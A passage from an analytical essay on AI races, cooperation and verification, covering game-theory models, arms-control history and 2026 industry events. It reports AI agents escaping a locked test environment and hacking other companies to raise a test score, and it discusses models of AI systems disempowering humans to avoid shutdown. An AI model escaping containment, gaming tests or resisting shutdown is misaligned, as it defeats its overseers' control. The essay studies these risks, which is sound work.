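| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was reliable. GPT-5.4 mini cut it less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. One early mistake stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from forming any trust over the next ten games, but did not change how much Sonnet checked.

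The models also lost trust after it had formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3, and Sonnet averaged 2.9 instead of 2.2.

The models differed in which teammates they checked. After a single early failure by D, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, compared with 3%. Opus and Sonnet still spread their checks evenly over the team, including teammates who had never been wrong, which Chen likens to collective punishment. But when D failed in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%, so these two models seem to need more evidence before they single out a teammate.

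Trust came back more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of the failures mattered more than their number. When D failed in games one and five instead of one and two, Sonnet aimed only 24% of its checks at D, no more than after a single failure. A simple count of errors would predict the opposite, because the second failure was more recent. An earlier good record didn't always help D. In the last three games, Opus was less suspicious of a D that had failed in games four and five than of one that had failed at the start, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious.

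In general, models that trusted more did better. GPT-5.1 kept the most coins in every condition, from 3.8 per agent when D was always right to 2.6 when D failed three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept about one, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered, rather than because of a wrong password. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable but fell behind Sonnet when D failed twice at the start, so no single level of trust was best in all conditions.

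Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safe policy. That is true where delay is dangerous, but in this game an agent dies every time the team hesitates, so the harm from suspicion is partly built into the rules. The samples are also small, with five or ten runs per condition, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

A more serious limitation is that D never tried to take advantage of anyone. Its errors followed a fixed schedule, so it didn't cheat more when the others stopped looking. When D was always right, GPT-5.1's team checked it in only about one game in 17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's team almost never did. Even GPT-5.1's rate, about 6%, would be too low to deter cheating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9. In Chen's game, a wrong password could still expose D, but a rival company that quietly skipped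 its safety tests might leave no such evidence. An AI agent that stopped checking after a few good results would be easy for such a company to exploit.

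## What changes when one agent could gain a lasting lead

Monitoring deters cheating only if the others can still punish a cheat once they find out. A company that skipped its safety tests and finished a far more powerful AI system first might be impossible to punish by then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a key issue is whether the winner of a race could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. It warns that officials who feared this might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

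### A one-in-ten chance

Suppose A and B play the usual prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, and B uses grim trigger. Cooperating is then worth 20 points to A in total, while defecting is worth 12 (3 now and 9 from all later rounds).

Now suppose that defecting on a cooperator also brings a 10% chance of a lasting lead, which pays 10 points in every later round. That lead would be worth 10 × 9 = 90 points to A now. Defecting is therefore worth

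3 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 90 = 20.1,

which is slightly more than 20, so A defects. The break-even chance is about 9.9%.

More patience makes ordinary cheating much easier to deter, but it hardly helps to deter a company that could gain a lasting lead. Even an almost perfectly patient company would defect if its chance of such a lead were above 11.1%, because the lead would last as long as the punishment would have.

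With a smaller chance of a lasting lead, such as 5%, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but A has more to lose by trusting a partner that defects. If the victim of a lasting lead gets 0 in every later round, A has to be at least 27% sure that B will cooperate before cooperating itself, compared with 11% when no lead is possible.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the extreme example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Tit for tat can't protect them, however long they expect to live near each other, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

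How big a lead an agent needs to disable a rival permanently depends on how quickly it can prepare an attack and how quickly the rival can prepare a defence. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two powerful AI systems, the second of which starts later. The first can permanently disable the second if preparing an attack takes less time than the second's lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20, any lag over 10 days is enough. If defence takes longer than attack, the first system wins even with no lag. The model assumes that the first system attacks as soon as it can and that the two can't bargain, so it shows when a lead could become permanent but doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

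### A promise the stronger side can't make

The prospect of a lead can break an agreement before anyone has gained that lead. In Fearon's main model, two states divide something worth 1 in each period. The state that is growing stronger proposes each division, and the declining state accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on.

Suppose the declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance from the next period on. The discount factor is 0.9, and war reduces its payoff by 0.1 per period. Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period.

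If the declining state waits, the rising state will soon offer it only enough to prevent a war, 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period. To keep the peace, the rising state can at most hand over everything in the first period. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 in total to the declining state, or 0.19 per period. That is less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

If war costs the rising state the same amount, it expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per period from fighting, so both states would be better off with any permanent split that gave the declining state between 0.5 and 0.7. But the rising state can't promise to stick to such a split, because next period it will be strong enough to demand more.

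This differs from the spread of fear between evenly matched rivals, which depends on each being unsure of the other's motives. Here each state knows exactly what the other wants. Fearon writes that the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, rather than an attack. That fear would remain even if inspectors proved that the rising state was honest today.

German leaders reasoned partly this way in 1914, when they feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He thinks this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim it was the only cause.

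The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that fighting follows when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In Powell's example, war follows if the declining state's power falls from 60% to 20% in one step. If the same fall were spread suitably over at least six periods, the rising state could buy peace by conceding nearly everything in the meantime.

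*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. For companies, the equivalent of war could be milder. A company that expected a rival to pull ahead next year might abandon a shared safety rule this year, while it still had a chance of winning.

### A race among AI teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety AI developers would give up to finish first. Their model has these variables:

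- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

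A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting when the two effects balance, at *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so the equilibrium safety level is

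*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, because if it chose any more safety, the second team would find it worthwhile to reduce its own safety and overtake.

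With *μ* at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. With ten teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is at least 80% in all three cases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which splitting up an industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

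As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Disaster is never more likely when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. But if teams already know their own, sharing that knowledge can help when skill (*μ*) and enmity (*e*) are both low. For two teams with both values at 0.5, sharing lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%.

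### Seeing capability and seeing conduct

That result is compatible with the case for monitoring, despite appearances, because the two concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns how strong its rivals are but never whether they are keeping an agreement. Every team also chooses its safety level only once, so nobody could respond to a breach. Monitoring deters cheating by revealing whether rivals are complying. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company had run its safety tests and still keep the quality of its systems secret from rivals.

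Information about capability can't always be separated from information about cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, a firm's capability is the sum of its past development speeds. Anyone who sees a sudden jump therefore knows that the firm has stopped holding back, so a firm that hides its capability also hides any cheating.

Their model also shows how a hidden lead becomes a lasting one. Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, and firms that show restraint develop AI at that slower speed. A firm that secretly races at top speed for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. Its rival then races too, but never catches up because both have the same top speed. In a middle range of disaster risk, restraint lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough. If the risk is very high, restraint can last however long the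 secrecy does.

Openness about capabilities tends to increase the danger when rivals can respond only by cutting corners. But rivals that can hold each other to an agreement need to know about new systems early.

### Humans and AI systems

The agent that gains a lead could be an AI system itself. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have at least moderate power. Humans would want to shut such a system down or change its goals, and it could not achieve its goals if they succeeded. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. With payoffs in thousands and the humans' listed first, the game is:

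| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. In an ordinary repeated game with these payoffs, a discount factor of one half would be enough for cooperation. But a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that conflict is the default under today's law. They add that conflict could arise even if every AI system shared its users' goals, because groups of humans are in conflict with one another.

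*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes to remedy this by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. It argues that these rights would allow humans and AI systems to make many small trades that benefit both. Each trade puts little at risk, and together they give both sides a reason to preserve the relationship. In the game above, peace is the best reply to peace only if future trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side. At a discount factor of 0.9, that means gains of more than 200 per round.

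Trade would turn the game into a stag hunt, so mutual attack would still be an equilibrium. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which peace can be stable only if the AI system expects to do worse by confronting humans than by avoiding confrontation. If it expects to do at least as well, humans have a strong reason to act first.

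The proposal also faces Fearon's problem. An AI system that is growing more capable may value human goods and services today but have little use for them later, and it can't easily and credibly promise to respect human property after that. Humans can also repeal the rights they grant. Trade works better when power is roughly balanced than when the balance is shifting rapidly, though it could provide more time if capabilities changed slowly.

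### Short leads

The case against cooperation weakens quickly if leads don't last. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the lead still gives the defector 10 a round, but only for a limited time, after which the defector gets 1 a round as before. If the lead lasts ten rounds, defecting is the better choice only when the chance of getting the lead is above 15%. That threshold rises to 24% for a five-round lead and 99% for a one-round lead.

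Rivals may also reach a point where a small lead isn't worth having. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) studies two equal states that can each build one unit of arms per period before the other reacts. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms as its victim to win. At two units each, a state that secretly built one more would have three against two and could win. At three each, it would have only four against three, which isn't enough. So both build up to three and stop, provided the build-up costs less than fighting at the start. If an attacker needed only 1.1 times as many arms, they would have to build 11 each. Poor monitoring also raises the stable level, because a state can then build more before its rival reacts.

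This result is less reassuring for AI, because the states reach stability by building more weapons, while cooperative development is meant to slow building down. The result also depends on each round adding a fixed amount. If AI systems help to build their successors, a secret round might instead multiply a company's capability by 1.5. The company's proportional advantage would then be the same at every level, so building up would never make either side safe.

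### Disasters that everyone shares

A risk of disaster should make defecting less attractive. In the running example, suppose defecting could also cause a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing from the next round on. When the chance of a lasting lead is 10%, a 1% risk of disaster is enough to restore cooperation, because defecting was barely worthwhile without it. When the chance of a lead is 20%, the risk has to be about 33% to do the same.

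Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared disaster doesn't deter racing. Suppose an advanced AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. It costs 10 to deploy and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 on average, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −200. The expected loss of 200 appears in both sums and cancels out, so each side rushes to deploy a system it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

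Each side feels more pressure to deploy first if it believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, and this added pressure grows the more it fears disaster. If each side thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first gains it another 100 points by keeping out the system it considers riskier.

But the cancellation depends on the rival deploying if you don't. If both sides held back for good, each would get 0, which is much better than −130. The example is a stag hunt, in which waiting is better for a side that is more than 35% sure its rival will wait too. The size of the disaster now matters as well. If its payoff is −10,000 instead of −1,000, the threshold falls to 3.5%.

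Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found restraint to be stable when the risk of disaster outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes rivals who haven't yet started to race. That distinction is fair, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pause mid-race, and restraint is an equilibrium for them when the risk is high enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether each side treats the other's deployment as inevitable, which depends as much on expectations as on payoffs.

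*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that states face a stag hunt. Its final payoffs are 5 each for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for the side left behind. These payoffs are judgements about the risks of racing and the benefits of cooperation, so someone who expected racing to bring a safe and decisive victory would choose different numbers.

The side that is behind usually has more reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, assigns a payoff of 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose racing brings a 15% chance that everyone gets nothing. The expected payoff from racing is then at most 0.85, even for a country that would otherwise be certain to win. If both countries hold back and are evenly matched, each expects 1 − *W*/2, so neither gains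 by racing if *W* is below 0.3. A frontrunner with an 80% chance of winning under mutual restraint has no reason to race unless *W* is above 0.75. For a laggard with a 20% chance, restraint is sure to be better only if *W* is below about 0.19.

Experimental evidence fits this pattern, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests. In the experiment's game, an unsafe round moves a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe round 1 step, and whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. Only a winner, or players who tie, can suffer the setback that wipes out their earnings. A loser keeps its earnings however unsafe it was, so the game provides little evidence about disasters that strike everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same race and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did,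 so average human behaviour may be a poor guide to what AI agents would do.

### Dividing the gains in advance

Rivals could also agree to share the prize, so that winning matters less. In the running example, with a 20% chance of a lasting lead, defecting is worth 28.2 points and cooperating is worth 20. If the leader had to split its 10 points a round equally with the other company, defecting would be worth 19.2.

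Tan proposes the same remedy, using clauses that commit the winner to share part of a windfall. With the numbers above, neither side gains by deploying first if the other receives at least 44% of the AI's value. Tan also recommends making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm. That could work unless the harm included the destruction of the courts, because nobody could then collect damages.

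Sharing is difficult because the winner has to give up some of its gains after it has become strong enough to refuse. Powell shows that a rising state can credibly promise only what it couldn't take back by force. In the example where the declining state's chance of winning falls to 20%, the rising state could later get 0.7 per period by fighting, so it can't credibly promise its rival more than 0.3. Even if the rising state gave up everything in the first period and left its rival 0.3 in every later one, peace would be worth only 0.37 per period to the declining state, less than the 0.5 it would get by fighting now.

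A division is more credible if the parties carry it out before anyone is ahead. Fearon points to "compensation" in European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. This gave them less reason to attack it, so a rising state could benefit by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. AI developers could similarly exchange shares in one another or put part of their computing power under joint control. But shares are worth something only while courts can enforce them, and joint control helps only if the leader can't seize the machines or do without them.

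## Whether rival states and AI companies restrain one another

States were trying to limit one another's weapons long before AI companies existed, but they have rarely succeeded. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this as puzzling as war. When two rivals arm, their weapons largely cancel out, so they could have negotiated the same result without spending the money.

The sums are large. Military spending in 2016 came to about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2% of the world's output. Coe and Vaynman study three settings in which attempts to limit arms mostly failed, and the arms races in those settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. (That measures how much arming went ahead, which isn't the same as counting agreements, and the Cold War probably makes up most of it.)

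The usual explanation for why rival states rarely agree to limit their arms is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman agree that states have this fear, but point out that a state can relieve its rival's fear by allowing inspections. Inspectors could watch every suspicious factory for a small fraction of what an arms race costs. It is harder to explain why states so often keep inspectors out, sometimes even when they have nothing to hide.

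### The inspector's temptation

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see things such as how well a base is defended or how little ammunition it holds. A state that lets them in therefore proves its honesty but also shows its rival where to strike.

In one model of arms control, one state could arm in secret, and the other could respond by arming too or by going to war. To avoid both, the second state offers better terms in their dispute in return for a promise not to arm, and withdraws the offer if it catches the first state cheating. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. If spies and satellites are good enough, the two states can make a "closed" deal with no inspections. Otherwise they need an "open" deal with inspections, which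 is impossible if inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also invite an attack.

The prisoner's dilemma used so far roughly shows how this happens. Suppose company A inspects company B, with the same discount factor of 0.9 and the same possible lasting lead as before. A still has to catch at least 11% of B's cheating, and A still breaks the deal itself if its chance of gaining the lead is above about 9.9%. But now what A learns by inspecting B raises that chance. If each percentage point of detection adds a point to the chance, no detection rate keeps both companies in the deal. If it adds only half a point, any rate between 11% and about 20% does.

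Now suppose that B also has a 5% chance of a lasting lead whenever it cheats. A then has to catch B about 54% of the time, but inspections that thorough would give A a 27% chance of a lead of its own, so the deal that worked before is now impossible.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections leaked nothing, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The result depends on their assumption that neither side can arm much before the other sees it, which fails if a single round of cheating is likely enough to win a lasting lead.

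The conflict between transparency and security is worse for some weapons than for others. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are big, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them with little access to other sites. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, and the explosives testing involved can look like ordinary military work, so inspectors would have to visit many bases. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. They also argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a rival that already has a hundred.

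### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had stopped its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to search Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme but were also where he lived. They also wanted to question the security office that had hidden the weapons and that protected him from assassins. Recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that the next inspection would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

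Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the war would have been avoided without this conflict seems too strong. Their own evidence shows that the United States wanted Saddam gone, and a government with that aim might have found another reason to invade. The case better supports the narrower claim that an honest state can look exactly like a cheating one.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one from its ordinary sources. The naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors, and they held back spending on big ships for more than a decade. Aircraft were different because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, as they had in defeated Germany under the Treaty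 of Versailles, and France insisted on them. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if inspectors exposed the shortage, France would stop believing Britain could defend it.

Limiting battleships freed money for other weapons, and the powers kept competing in those. Germany and Japan later abandoned the naval limits.

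In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed to limit weapons they could count from above. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could see the silos. Medium-range missiles on trucks were harder to count, since they could move at night. From 1980 to 1983 the Americans proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most secret American factories.

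The second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, succeeded with a much narrower plan. The Americans proposed inspecting only one production site, where a sensor would show only whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type. Both sides knew some cheating could go undetected, but thought it would be too little to matter. The talks produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated all such land-based missiles.

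The same two rivals failed under one set of inspection rules and succeeded under another, which is good evidence that rules decide the outcome. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in 1985, and a new leader might have accepted inspections that his predecessors refused. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders came to see their military's objections as bureaucratic excess, which could be because the plan was better or because the leaders were different.

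### When adversaries do agree

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval inside a state, such as a change of leader, can make arms control more likely because its rival no longer knows what to expect. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings write them down as a hedge, with light monitoring, while those that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on an agreement but demand intensive inspection. The 1987 missile treaty looks like the second kind.

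Her argument conflicts with the models in which uncertainty about a rival's motives spreads fear, unless the effect of uncertainty depends on whether the rival could turn out better or worse than expected. A state that already expects the worst can only learn that its rival is better than it thought. Doubt helps cooperation in a finite game in much the same way, when the other player might turn out not to be selfish.

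Agreements also end. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Satellites can count silos and bombers but can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty needed on-site inspections. These stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although it said it would keep to the limits. Vladimir Putin complained that the Americans wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked with drones and, he said, with Western help. Whatever his real motive, Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this objection. The treaty expired in February 2026, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limiting them.

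Rivals have restrained each other for years at a time with very little trust, mostly where cheating was slow and visible from outside. But that restraint covered only a small part of what the same rivals built.

### What an AI agreement would have to check

An agreement to develop AI more slowly could limit the chips that developers own, the training runs that produce new models, or what developers do with the models afterwards. Outsiders can observe some of these much more easily than others.

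| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can see | What a closer check would involve | What that check could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip sales, large buildings, electricity use | Counting chips inside data centres | Where a rival's computing power is and how to attack it |
| Training runs | Total computing power, finished models | Records kept by the chips, and repeating parts of the training | Training methods, data and perhaps the model itself |
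| Use of models | Very little | Staff-level access to records of what AI systems are doing | Research plans, customers' data and security weaknesses |

A limit on big new data centres might need few inspectors or none. Like battleships, large data centres take a long time to build. They also draw a great deal of power, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips they use. Timing a chip's reply to a signal could also help to verify its location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back.

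Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, though. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. They would only need to check a small random sample of chips. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, however many chips the company had. Checking 77 would be enough for the 54% needed in the harder example above.

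But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so they would miss a hidden data centre. A snapshot is also a copy of the company's most valuable property. The obvious way to protect it is to use a device that both sides have examined and that reports only whether a run broke the rules, similar to the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Designing one that neither side could fool is much harder than recognising a missile by its size.

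The use of AI models, like aircraft production, is hard to inspect. Much of the concern in 2026 is about AI systems that help build their successors, and from outside that work looks like any other programming. To identify it, an inspector would have to know what the systems were working on, which means seeing nearly everything the company does.

Rival companies in one country can resolve the conflict between inspection and secrecy more easily than rival states can. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in theory remove the conflict by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the rules had been kept. States rarely trust anyone to do this, and the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence shows why. Companies already let auditors and bank supervisors see their secrets, and they can sue or complain to the government if those secrets leak.

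### From the July letter to the Accord

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said that AI companies might have to pace development so that society could adapt, Axios reported.

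A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not yet for a slowdown. The request was sensible because the inspection methods above mostly don't exist in a form that rivals would accept.

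In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about the race toward self-improving AI, and within days Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk also backed a slower pace.

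Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compared this to treaties that capped missiles without abolishing them. Coe and Vaynman's model partly supports the comparison, because a modest limit leaves less to gain by cheating. But a speed limit would be harder to verify than a cap on missiles, which can be counted, because self-improvement is the activity that is hardest to see from outside.

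Coordination among the companies soon faced a legal challenge. Amodei had written that some forms of it would need government support, while Altman had said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law exists to break up cartels, and it provides no simple way to distinguish a promise to sell less from a promise to build more carefully. Companies take a small legal risk when they merely say they favour caution and a bigger one when they sign a contract with penalties, so the law is also likely to discourage the most useful kind of agreement.

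The White House offered the companies a safer way to agree. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

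The signatories and the government disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products on the day of the signing, and *The New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety, while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

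### A speed limit and two summits

In November Amodei published an outline of a law for frontier AI companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

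A waiting period is a clever rule because an evaluator inside the company only needs to know when a model was finished and when staff began using it for research, which is far easier to establish than how dangerous the model is. A rival government couldn't check those dates by satellite, so the rule still requires someone inside the company.

Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also describes a way for companies to influence each other without any agreement. When a researcher turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks the researcher to tell those companies why. He says that after a few such messages, they become much more interested in the practice. This could well work for practices that require little time or money, but it seems less likely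 to persuade a company to fall months behind.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Congress may become more receptive in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, but that alone wouldn't make the proposals law.

During a state visit in September, the US and Chinese governments took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement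 released after the talks included this.

A hotline can still help prevent Schelling's spiral, because a government that can ask what happened is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But it doesn't limit what governments do, and it works only if they choose to report their own accidents.

The table sorts the year's main steps by whether they slow anyone's development, what stands behind them, and whether an outsider checks.

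| Step | Slows development? | What stands behind it | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause (July) | Yes, temporarily | The company's own choice | No |
| Employees' letter (July) | No | Signatures | No |
| Leaders' calls for a slower pace (September) | Not by themselves | Public statements | No |
| US-China incident hotline (September) | No | A political promise | No |
| White House accord (September) | No | Signatures without legal force | Promised |
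| Evaluators inside Anthropic (since September) | No | The company's own commitment | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day limit | Yes | The company's own choice | Possible, through the evaluators |
| Amodei's proposed law (November) | It would | Nothing yet | It would require one |
| Shenzhen talks (November) | No | Spoken statements | No |

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws make it easier to see what AI companies are doing, but they don't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

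As of early December 2026, no binding agreement limits how fast any of these companies or either of the two countries develops AI. The restraint that did occur came from single companies acting alone. This counts slightly against the view that the companies are in a pure prisoner's dilemma, since no company would then hold back first. But a short pause after a frightening accident, or a wait of two weeks, gives up very little. These cases show that companies will slow down when they lose little by it or when their own systems have alarmed them. Whether they would slow down if it meant losing the lead is still untested.

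### A pact without trust

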